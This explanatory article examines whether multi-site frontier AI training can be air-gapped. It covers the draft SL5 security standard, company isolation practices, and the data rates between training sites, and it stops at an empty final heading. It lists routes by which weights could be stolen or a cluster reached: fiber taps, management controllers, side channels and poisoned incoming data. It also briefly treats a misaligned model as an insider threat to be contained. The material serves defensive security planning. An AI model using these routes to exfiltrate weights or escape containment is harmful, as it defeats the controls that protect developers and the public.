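# Can frontier AI training be air-gapped when it spans several data centers?

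## What an air gap is and what it would mean for a training cluster

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks. Data enters or leaves an air-gapped system only on physical media, such as a hand-carried disk, or through a one-way device. The usual one-way device is a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Governments keep some of their most sensitive computers behind air gaps, and security specialists now propose something similar for the computers that train the most capable AI models.

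Frontier training clusters are hard to air-gap. Companies spread some of their largest training runs over several data centers, joined into one system by long fiber links. Each data center also depends on outside power, building systems with their own networks, and vendors who repair the hardware. Whether an air gap is possible depends on which of these connections a company could close and how much isolation it wants.

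### What a training run consists of

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer combines an input with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, producing an output such as the next word of a text. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and improves them in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of training data through the model, measure how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and compute a gradient, which is a set of corrections to the weights that would reduce the error on that batch, normally one number per weight. Software then applies the corrections before the next step. A frontier training run, which aims to roughly match or exceed the most capable existing models, repeats this process for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized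 chips, often many more.

No single chip could get through the training data in a lifetime, so engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, they split each batch among groups of chips, and each group works with a full copy of the model. Each group computes a different gradient because it saw different data, so the groups have to combine their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. This exchange is called synchronization. In an ordinary run it happens at every step, and each group sends roughly as much data as the model itself contains, because the gradient has a number for each weight. The exchange runs over short cables when all the chips are in one building, but it has to travel over long-distance links when they are in different data centers.

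The cluster also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other data engineers need to resume training after a failure. Checkpoints matter for security because a late one is nearly the finished model, so a thief need not wait for the run to end. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its maker's restrictions. That alone would interest a foreign government. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI laboratories come close to automating their own research, more of a frontier model's value will come from speeding up that research than from serving customers. This would give a state a stronger motive to steal the model, which could speed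 up its own research too. If it could not steal the model, it might try to damage it instead. Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

Weights also suit isolation better than most secrets do. RAND, a US research institute, contrasts them with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, while the insights are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But nobody can train a model while its weights are locked away. OpenAI pointed out in an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, that researchers need the weights on working research computers, and that attackers can target those computers and the credentials that open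 them. Security specialists call the unauthorized removal of protected data exfiltration, and for a training cluster that data is mainly the weights.

### Three degrees of isolation

People use "air-gapped" and "offline" for at least three different arrangements, and much of the public argument arises because they mean different ones.

The mildest version is to deny the model live internet access. This is relevant only because companies now use reinforcement learning, a stage that usually follows the basic training on text. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Many of the tasks involve writing and running programs or looking things up. A company can let those programs reach the real internet, or it can give them a stored copy of the web and block everything else. Blocking them limits what the model can reach, but engineers may still log in from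 their offices and monitoring data may still flow out, so it does not hinder a spy who gets in through an engineer's laptop.

A closed network goes further and has no connection to outside networks, though it may still join several sites by encrypted links. An engineer in one city can work on machines in another, and nobody on the internet can address the machines at either site. But the fiber between the sites runs through ground that the company does not control. Anyone who taps it gets encrypted data, so the network's isolation is only as good as the encryption and the devices that perform it, called inline encryptors. These sit at the edge of each site, where they encrypt everything that leaves over the link and decrypt everything that arrives.

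With a strict air gap around one facility, no cable carries data across the perimeter, except perhaps through a one-way data diode. Training data and code go in on disks and results come out on disks. Researchers either work inside the building or wait for the disks to be carried in and out.

Small-scale training under strict isolation is already a commercial product. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system on which US government agencies can customize NVIDIA's Nemotron models in air-gapped environments, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. NVIDIA publishes the weights of these models, so the agencies start from a model that someone else has already trained on other machines at great expense. The product is decent evidence that training software can work without an outside connection, but it is hardly evidence about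 a training run that needs a gigawatt of power.

Even a strict air gap does not guarantee security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks as one way an attacker might reach model weights. It also lists side channels, which leak information through physical by-products such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Anything brought in on disk can also carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until screening clears it. They concede that even the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated adversary who plants harmful material in training data.

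### The draft SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced security levels for AI, which grade defenses by the attackers they could withstand. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn SL5 into requirements that a builder or a buyer of chips could follow. They wrote a draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that draws on security engineers from the leading laboratories, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is not binding and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Its acknowledgments include senior security officers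 at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that being listed does not mean endorsement.

SL5 is a security posture that "could plausibly thwart" an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. They could recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, break into a building, or do all of these while also attacking the network. The stated aim is modest because the attacker is so capable. A company worried only about ordinary criminals would have little reason to meet the requirements below, so an objection to them may really be an objection to planning for this attacker.

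The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no external connections, and the draft calls it air-gapped. But it may span several data centers and remote offices (the draft's example is San Francisco) over encrypted links, so by the stricter usage it is a closed network. All of its hardware sits in "Red Zones", which follow US government construction rules for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets. Wireless devices are banned there, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Researchers can test new code on this outer network fairly freely, and AI models can run experiments there in confined environments.

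It contains the weight enclaves. Each enclave is an isolated network within one facility where systems can access the weights directly. Training and every other operation that needs the weights happen there, including running the model to answer queries and studying its internal workings. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot experiment interactively on its machines. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying out the weights would take impractically long. Data too large to send under this limit travels on encrypted physical media. A laboratory may set up enclaves at several facilities, but it may not connect them directly by network.

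Neither layer is a strict air gap around one facility, though the draft calls both "air-gapped". The outer network has no outside connections but can extend across a continent. An enclave stays in one facility but keeps a slow live connection to the outer network, through which code arrives and the model's answers leave. A laboratory would get a strict air gap only by putting its whole SL5 Network, including offices, on a single site.

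These restrictions would severely limit training across several sites. Training uses the weights, so it has to happen inside an enclave, and an enclave cannot extend beyond its facility. Two sites sharing a run would therefore be two enclaves, and every synchronization would have to pass between them. A gradient is about as big as the weights, so a cap on data transfer tight enough to stop a theft of the weights would also stop the gradient. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training "may prove infeasible under this constraint" or may need methods very different from current ones. The only alternative they offer, which they label speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

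The draft is less certain about the rule than the wording of its controls suggests. It leaves open whether a long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryptors in series. If it cannot, the draft expects the physical-media rule to heavily constrain distributed training or preclude it. The draft also invites evidence that would change the requirement. The ban on networked enclaves therefore looks like a cautious default that a good enough argument about encryption might overturn. For now, the draft relies on encrypted links to protect a laboratory's code and experiments but not its weights, which is defensible if stolen weights are the worst loss.

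### Where practice stands

The leading companies' announcements so far concern the model's own access to the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new controls that isolate its higher-risk workloads from the internet, designed so that one compromised workload would not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. On October 23, OpenAI moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Ammon News, in *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the* (2026), quotes the company's commitment to "conduct frontier model training with no internet access". Cached copies and simulations replace the live web. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's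 October move.

OpenAI's frontier training has run without live internet access since autumn 2026, which is a real change but not an air gap. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. OpenAI's policy is meant to keep a model in training from reaching outside systems, whereas the SL5 draft is mainly about keeping a foreign intelligence service from reaching the model. The draft counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it. The two aims overlap, since removing a physical connection stops traffic in both directions, but a company can do a lot to contain a model while doing little to protect it from foreign intelligence services.

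Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune in October 2026 that cutting data centers off from the internet would require research teams to "essentially be embedded inside of data centers in Iowa or wherever else". According to Ammon News's account of the remarks, Adler doubted that the safety gain would justify so large a burden for a company acting alone. The need to relocate is an argument against a strict air gap around one facility. It is a much weaker argument against a closed network, which can extend to a secure office in San Francisco so that researchers don't have to move, though somebody has to guard the long link. Adler's concern about the overall burden is harder to dismiss. OpenAI wrote that the engineering for its August measures, which stopped well short of a closed network, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still waiting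 to move to the new environments.

### The connections a run depends on

Taking the internet away from the model leaves a multi-site run with at least five kinds of connection to the world beyond its walls.

1. The fiber between sites carries gradients or weights at every synchronization. A company can try to inspect this traffic, cap it or encrypt it, or it can reduce the need for it by synchronizing rarely or shipping disks.
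2. The building management system, meaning the computers and sensors that run a building's cooling, power distribution, fire protection and doors, often has remote connections for the contractors who look after it. The electricity supply comes from outside as well.
3. Each server board typically carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can monitor, restart and reprogram the server even when the server is off. Operators reach these controllers over an out-of-band network, separate from the one that carries the training traffic.
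4. Chips and network parts fail throughout a long run. Vendors supply the replacements, the firmware updates and sometimes the technicians, and they may want diagnostic data or the broken part back.
5. A site abroad also depends on its host government, which has legal and physical power over the land, the staff and the power lines.

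## Why training runs are spread over several sites

Companies join distant data centers mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The largest AI sites have now reached roughly that size. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates their capacity from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* starts from projections that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by 2030.

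### Limits of the grid

A company that wants grid power for a data center has to apply for a connection and wait for a study of whether the local lines and power plants can handle the new load. For requests above 200 megawatts, Epoch AI puts the processing time at over 55 months (about 4.6 years). Construction is faster. The sites Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, though those figures rely partly on the companies' own projections. A company that relied on the grid alone could therefore have finished buildings without power.

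Some companies generate their own power while they wait. xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Meta each started a large site on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. Epoch AI regarded this as a stopgap and knew of no AI data center planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, but developers' plans have since grown. By January 2026, the largest projects in Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) were campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid supply. These are only proposals, and generating that much power from gas would require something like a large new pipeline. But if many of them succeed, the main reason for spreading out training runs will weaken.

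Transmission lines set a second limit. The highest-capacity corridors in the US, which carry two circuits at 765 kilovolts, deliver 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A 10-gigawatt campus would need more than one such corridor to itself unless it had power plants nearby. This limit hardly affects a one-gigawatt site. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the utility NextEra, said some places could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work".

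Utilities also hesitate to commit to a single huge customer. They would have to pay for new lines and equipment, and could lose that money if demand for AI fell or the customer went bankrupt. Several smaller data centers in different regions are less risky, because a utility could more easily find another buyer for each one's power. This obstacle is commercial, so a company with enough money or a rich enough partner can probably overcome it. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build their data centers.

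Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern US. Each site would sit near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect them. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The plants are illustrative, and nobody has proposed building this. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company that would otherwise wait several years for enough power has little financial reason not to spread its run over several sites. This calculation leaves out the added security burden. The company would have to guard 23 perimeters, and most of the cable would run underground along public highways.

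### Buildings on one campus

A company that says it trained a model across "multiple data centers" may mean neighboring buildings or sites that are far apart. Companies often call each building a data center, whereas Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings under one owner or operator as a single data center, with 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb. The difference matters for isolation because a cable between neighboring buildings may never leave the company's land.

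The best-documented case is Llama 4, which Meta trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Its predecessor, Llama 3, needed 16,000 GPUs and fit in one building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama 4 deployment from inside Meta, and its measurements suggest that the buildings were close together. The 99th-percentile delay was 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 microseconds within one. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so the extra 45 microseconds would allow for roughly nine kilometers, or less if extra switches caused part of the delay.

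A training run can need more power than one building can supply long before it needs more than one campus. Converge Digest reports that Meta moved all work out of five adjacent production data centers and dug new fiber trenches to pool enough power and cooling for a cluster of 129,000 GPUs.

The Llama 4 buildings are connected through switches that Meta installed for training, which isolates the traffic better than a general office or web network would. It is less clear how fully Meta separates this network from its others. Meta (2025) recounts that the company built regions of several buildings, and the long-distance network between its data centers, to give users everywhere the same service. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes one part of that long-distance network, which runs to places where Meta connects with outside carriers. Meta's engineers have applied some of the same designs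 to extending AI clusters between data centers. This is not evidence that gradients travel over the same cables as Facebook's traffic, but a company like Meta would have to build a closed network deliberately, after two decades of habitually connecting its systems.

### Campuses in one region

Google was training across data centers before Meta. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on its own TPU chips in several data centers, synchronizing them at every step over its internal networks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer chips. Neither report gives the distance between the data centers. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. This is a guess based on its estimate that the run used 20 to 200 megawatts. A run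 of that size would not have needed a second campus.

Google has the sites for a regional cluster. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described three campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It forecast that the four would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Epoch AI's estimates, which measure capacity in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip, show why Google would combine them. In mid-2026 each site had the equivalent of 80,000 to 160,000 H100s, and the four together had about 510,000. That total is much closer to the 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus, then the largest single site. Google has not confirmed a run that spans all four.

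Google has disclosed more about its network. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, April 2026) describes a new network, Virgo, which carries traffic between chips, and an existing one, Jupiter, which connects sites for very large runs. Jupiter also connects the chips to storage and general-purpose computers, and Google Cloud describes it as their route to Google's global network. This is close to the opposite of a closed network, since the system that joins two training sites also leads to much of the rest of Google. Google can separate this traffic with software and encryption, but the isolation then depends on those controls working.

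Google Cloud says the new design can combine more than one million TPUs at multiple sites into one training cluster, but Google did not name a model trained this way. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt cluster in several buildings within "a single larger region". The layer of switches that joins the buildings can also connect GPUs in different regions, but the description does not show a frontier training run across regions.

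### Sites in different states

Microsoft has gone furthest in linking distant data centers. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire says are roughly 700 miles and five states apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building the second site so far from the first. The sites communicate over Microsoft's AI wide area network (AI WAN), which uses 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber. Microsoft laid some of this fiber for the network and repurposed some it had acquired years earlier.

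"Dedicated" here means reserved for AI work, and the network is far from closed. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the Atlanta site also connects to earlier generations of AI supercomputers and to the wider set of data centers behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Fairwater network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team, its Copilot products and other customers' workloads. Microsoft says it divides up the traffic to give each job the performance it needs, which is a different aim from stopping an intruder who has broken into one tenant's systems.

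Microsoft does not say which older supercomputers it has connected to the new backbone. Its earlier clusters for OpenAI were in Iowa and Arizona, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* estimates that the Arizona cluster grew to about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings. If the backbone reaches clusters like these, anyone turning it into a closed network would have to bring each one up to the same standard or disconnect it.

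Microsoft's announcement also came before the two sites could do much together. The first Wisconsin building opened about five months later, on April 16, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Since then, Microsoft has had a real incentive to train across both sites. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in mid-2026, more than 1.5 times as much as Prometheus.

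Even so, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has named a frontier model trained across the pair. The clearest statement about a 2026 model points to one site. According to *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI also trains frontier models on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, but these could be separate runs at each location. OpenAI had earlier confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, but clusters can be next door to each other.

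Meta's evidence on long distances comes from experiments. Li and colleagues write that grid limits are pushing the company toward regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. To prepare, they connected groups of GPUs through spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long to imitate the distance between sites. Their main tests of this kind used 128 GPUs, and they simulated runs of 100,000. NVIDIA has tested training between two real data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, on a model with 340 billion weights. In mid-2026, Epoch AI wrote that clusters made of several networked campuses were "uncommon today" and that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

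In a confirmed case outside the commercial laboratories, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, have trained models jointly while keeping restricted data at the site that owns it. According to *From Pilots to Production* (2026), each laboratory trains on its own data, and a central server coordinates the work and combines the results, so the laboratories send weights over the network instead of raw data. After unclassified experiments, they moved the system to classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer. Operators with very strict security rules have therefore accepted training across distant sites, but they did so to protect the data, and they let the weights leave each site. The draft SL5 standard instead gives priority to protecting the weights, which it keeps in one place.

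### When companies will distribute

Epoch AI argues that a distributed run is feasible but expects companies to avoid one for as long as they can. Long links can fail, and they make it harder to schedule work and save checkpoints. Each additional state has its own permits and its own shortage of skilled workers. A single large site is also the safer investment, because it can run any training method that a distributed cluster can, while a future method that needs more communication might work only on one site. Epoch AI therefore forecasts single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and distributed clusters once a company wants more than 10 gigawatts. The forecast leaves open what companies will do between those two figures, where the largest runs of the next few years may well fall.

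Microsoft holds that frontier training already needs several sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said that other companies had not yet met the problem "because they haven't gotten to the scale we're at now". Microsoft sells the resulting capacity, so it has an interest in presenting distribution as unavoidable. The record so far fits Epoch AI's forecast better, because GPT-5.5 was trained on one campus and single sites keep growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026.

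That growth may soon pause, because Epoch AI expects no data center to have much more computing capacity than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A company that wanted substantially more computing power for one run before then would have to link several sites, so it would not be surprising to see the first confirmed frontier run between distant states in that period.

Companies that prefer large sites still link them. Microsoft can use its backbone to move jobs to wherever chips are idle, so the link is useful even if no single run ever crosses it. Of the AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus has the largest planned capacity, at about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. By then the campus could probably hold a very large run by itself, but disconnecting it would take away some of Microsoft's ability to move jobs between sites.

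## How much data crosses the links between sites

Traffic between two training sites depends mainly on the size of the model and how often the sites synchronize. Distance adds delay but does not change how much data the sites must send. A rough estimate therefore needs only the number of weights, the number of bits used for each value, and the length of a training step.

### One training step on two sites

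Suppose a company trains one model at two sites by data parallelism, with each site processing half of each batch. The chips at each site run their half through the model (the forward pass), measure the error, and work back from the last layer to the first to compute a gradient (the backward pass). The sites then exchange their gradients and add them up, and software at each site applies the total to its own copy of the weights. In this basic arrangement, the weights never have to cross the link between the sites.

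The simplest exchange is for each site to send its whole gradient to every other site. That works well for two sites, but with 23 sites each would have to send its gradient 22 times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, in which the participants form a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are participants. The pieces travel around the ring, and each participant adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on, until each holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then go around again until everyone has all of them. With p participants, each sends 2 × (p − 1) / p times the size of the gradient. With two sites, each therefore sends exactly the size of one gradient, half as raw numbers for the other site to add up and half as finished totals.

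As the ring grows, the amount of data each site sends per step approaches twice the size of the gradient. In a bidirectional ring of p sites, each site sends half of its data clockwise and half counterclockwise, so each link carries (p − 1) / p of a gradient in each direction. With 23 sites, that is about 96%. The estimate of "one model's worth of data in each direction per step" is exact for two sites joined by one link and close enough for a large ring.

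A better algorithm for combining gradients would not reduce the traffic between two sites much. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) proves that if the participants are divided into two groups, every piece of the data they are combining has to cross between the groups at least once in each direction. To send less, a company has to use fewer bits per number or stop combining the full gradients at every step, as in methods that synchronize infrequently.

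In a real run, no single chip holds the whole model, but the total amount of data exchanged is the same. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Meta with 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, on a model with several trillion weights. The team divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192 and spread one copy of the model over each group. Each GPU exchanged gradients only with the 11 GPUs that held the same slice of the model in the other groups, and the exchange ran as thousands of small rings in parallel.

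### From one step to a data rate

The average rate follows directly:

**average rate in each direction = number of weights × bits per number ÷ seconds per step**

For a model with 2 trillion weights, a gradient that uses 16 bits (two bytes) per weight is 32 trillion bits, or 4 terabytes (TB). If a step takes 10 seconds, the link has to carry an average of 3.2 trillion bits per second, or 3.2 terabits per second (Tbps), in each direction.

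These numbers are illustrative but close to real ones. Epoch AI gives 2 trillion weights for Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama 4 model. A 4 TB gradient divided among 8,192 GPUs comes to about 490 megabytes per GPU, near the top of the 200 to 500 megabyte range for which Salpekar and colleagues designed their exchange. Their steps averaged about 20 seconds, and at that pace the example would need only 1.6 Tbps.

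An ordinary internet connection could not carry this traffic, because each exchange would take 53 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). A single pair of long-distance fibers, one for each direction, can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbps with standard equipment, and the example would need only four.

Here, a step lasts from one update of the weights to the next. A site can lower the data rate by running several smaller batches and adding up their gradients before each exchange, as Avesani and colleagues show in a worked example. But enlarging the batch beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, hardly improves the gradient. Past that point, a company that adds chips gets shorter steps instead. Each exchange carries the same amount of data, but exchanges happen more often, so the rate rises.

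The average also understates the capacity a company would have to install, because training traffic comes in bursts. The chips send at close to the full speed of the link, then send almost nothing while they compute. A 3.2 Tbps link would suffice only if it ran constantly, and there is normally no gradient to send during the forward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass, so about 6.7 of the 10 seconds are available, and the link would need 4.8 Tbps. If the sites waited until the backward pass ended and allowed half a second for the exchange, they would need 64 Tbps.

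### A network for 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI's hypothetical training run over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometers of fiber shows how large these numbers could become. It assumes a model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 100 days. Epoch AI extrapolated from published work on the critical batch size to get a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

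The batch size is the least certain of these assumptions. The largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, was 63 million tokens, about one-seventeenth as large as the one assumed here. If the critical batch size were half the extrapolated figure, each step would take half as long and the average traffic would double.

Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take no more than 5% of the computing time, even if none of it overlapped with the computation. The gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). A link of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites would transmit it in about 190 milliseconds. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and switch delays are negligible, so an exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, one-thirtieth of that link's.

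Most of that capacity would sit idle, because the link is busy for less than 5% of each step. Sending the same gradient over the whole 4.8-second step would take only about 240 Tbps, one twenty-fifth of the capacity, and would fit on five fiber pairs instead of about 120. A real schedule could not use every moment of the step, but it could get much closer to 240 Tbps than to 6 Pbps. Anyone who has to buy a device for every channel, such as an encryptor, would need far fewer of them if the engineers designed for a rate near the lower figure.

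A second design from the same period reached a similar scale. In *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) planned a training run for a model with about 96 trillion weights, split between two sites, one on each US coast. They calculated that 20 Gbps of long-distance capacity per GPU would hide the 30-millisecond delay between the coasts behind computation, provided the link lost no data. With roughly 800,000 GPUs at each site, the total is about 16 Pbps.

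The $410 million cost of Epoch AI's network consists of about $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. Per kilometer, burying a cable costs about $53,000, while enough fiber and casing for 6 Pbps costs only $6,700, so extra capacity adds little to the cost of a trench.

The estimate includes the fiber and switches but not the optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back at both ends of every channel. Gherghescu and colleagues put the price of a 400 Gbps transceiver for use inside a data center at about $1,000. At 6 Pbps, a ring of 23 links would need roughly 690,000 of them, or $690 million, and long-distance models cost more. Adding them would more than double the estimated network cost. This would hardly change the conclusion, since Epoch AI puts the buildings at $90 billion and the computers at another $150 billion. Including transceivers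 does, however, make network equipment a larger share of the total cost, and that share grows with the capacity of the links.

### Traffic between Meta's buildings

Published measurements from production runs are rare, and the best come from Meta. Li and colleagues describe how its engineers assign each kind of communication to a part of the network. GPUs that share the arithmetic within a single layer have to communicate many times per layer, so the engineers keep them in one zone of a building. Groups that hold different layers may sit in different zones. Only data parallelism, which communicates least often, runs between buildings.

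With this arrangement, 11.3% of the traffic crosses from one building to another. The longer delay between buildings (85 microseconds at the 99th percentile, compared with 40 within a building) hardly slows training, because the GPUs can start sending the gradient for the last layer while they are still computing the gradients for earlier ones. Nearly all of the exchange therefore happens during computation.

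The 11.3% can't be converted to an absolute rate because the paper does not state the total. The figure does show how much a company can reduce long-distance traffic by choosing carefully where each part of the work runs. A run with a different layout could send far more data between buildings.

Meta's production system also sends weights between buildings. To save memory, it uses fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices when it needs them. If the slices are spread over two buildings, each building has to send its share to the other at every step. An eavesdropper who could read both directions of an unencrypted link would see the entire model within one step. The engineers can avoid sending weights by using a hybrid version that keeps a complete set of slices in each building and sends only gradients across. The hybrid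 needs more memory, but Li and colleagues, who studied it for its speed, found that it made each step 6.83% faster when the links between buildings were very congested.

Tests over up to 500 kilometers of spooled fiber measured the time taken by individual exchanges among up to 16 GPUs, but did not include training a model. In most cases the time rose in proportion to the distance. The exception was the largest exchange, 2 gigabytes among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers.

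Lost data may be a bigger problem than delay. Meta's links between regions lose packets (the small units in which a network sends data) more than 20 times as often as links within a building, and the sender must resend them. Li and colleagues simulated a run on 100,000 GPUs and raised the delay from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to about 200 kilometers of fiber. Each step of data-parallel training took 7% longer without losses and 30% longer when the network lost 0.02% of packets. A company that adds encryptors or inspection devices to a link would therefore have to make sure they don't drop packets, even if they add very little delay.

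### Splitting the model by layers

A company can also divide the model between sites, a method called pipeline parallelism. One site holds the earlier layers and the other holds the later ones. For each piece of training data, the first site runs its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second. The second site finishes the forward pass, begins the backward pass, and returns the gradients of those activations, which the first site uses to work out how to correct its layers. Neither site needs the other's weights or weight gradients.

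The traffic then depends on the amount of training data and no longer on the number of weights. For each token, the sites send one activation, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model. In each direction, a step therefore carries:

**tokens per batch × width × bits per number**

Suppose the 2-trillion-weight model has a width of 16,000 and trains on batches of 60 million tokens, close to the largest batches used for DeepSeek-V3. The sites would send about 1.9 TB each way per step, compared with 4 TB with data parallelism. At 125 million tokens per batch, the two methods would send the same amount.

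This calculation favors pipeline parallelism mostly for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so engineers can add weights without adding much computation or making the model wider. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, uses 288 billion of its 2 trillion weights for each token. Gherghescu and colleagues point out that data parallelism has to synchronize the gradients of all the experts, so its traffic grows with every expert added, while the activations that pipeline parallelism sends stay the same size. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, would have a gradient under 0.6 TB if it had 288 billion weights. With the same width and batch, data parallelism would then send less than a third as much data as pipeline parallelism.

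Experiments at Meta support this. Li and colleagues restricted the links between two clusters to one-sixteenth of what the GPUs could send. A dense model with 17 billion weights trained 28% faster with data parallelism between the clusters, while a 40-billion-weight model with 128 experts trained 49% faster with pipeline parallelism. With small enough batches, pipeline parallelism was faster for the dense model too. These tests used 64 and 128 GPUs, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier run, but the reason for the difference, the size of the messages, should still apply.

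Pipeline parallelism works poorly over long distances because the second site can't start on a piece of data until the first site's activations arrive, so chips sit idle during any delay that the schedule fails to hide. In the simulation with lost packets and a delay of 1,000 microseconds, pipeline-parallel steps took 1.93 times as long, while data-parallel steps took 1.30 times as long. Many schedules also give each site several separate groups of layers, which keeps the chips busier but makes the data cross the link repeatedly. If the data crossed three times in each pass instead of once, the sites in the example would send 5.8 TB each way, and pipeline parallelism would lose its advantage over data parallelism.

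Better scheduling can reduce the waiting. *GeoPipe* (2025) evaluated a method for pipeline training between data centers joined by 120 kilometers of fiber with a total capacity of 3.2 Tbps. The method cut the share of time chips spent idle by 79% compared with a conventional schedule. The models had 13 and 72 billion weights, which is considerably smaller than frontier models.

Pipeline parallelism has an unintended security advantage. Each site holds only part of the model, so a thief who breaks into one site can't copy the whole model from the machines there. With data parallelism, every site has a complete copy.

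### Time to copy the weights

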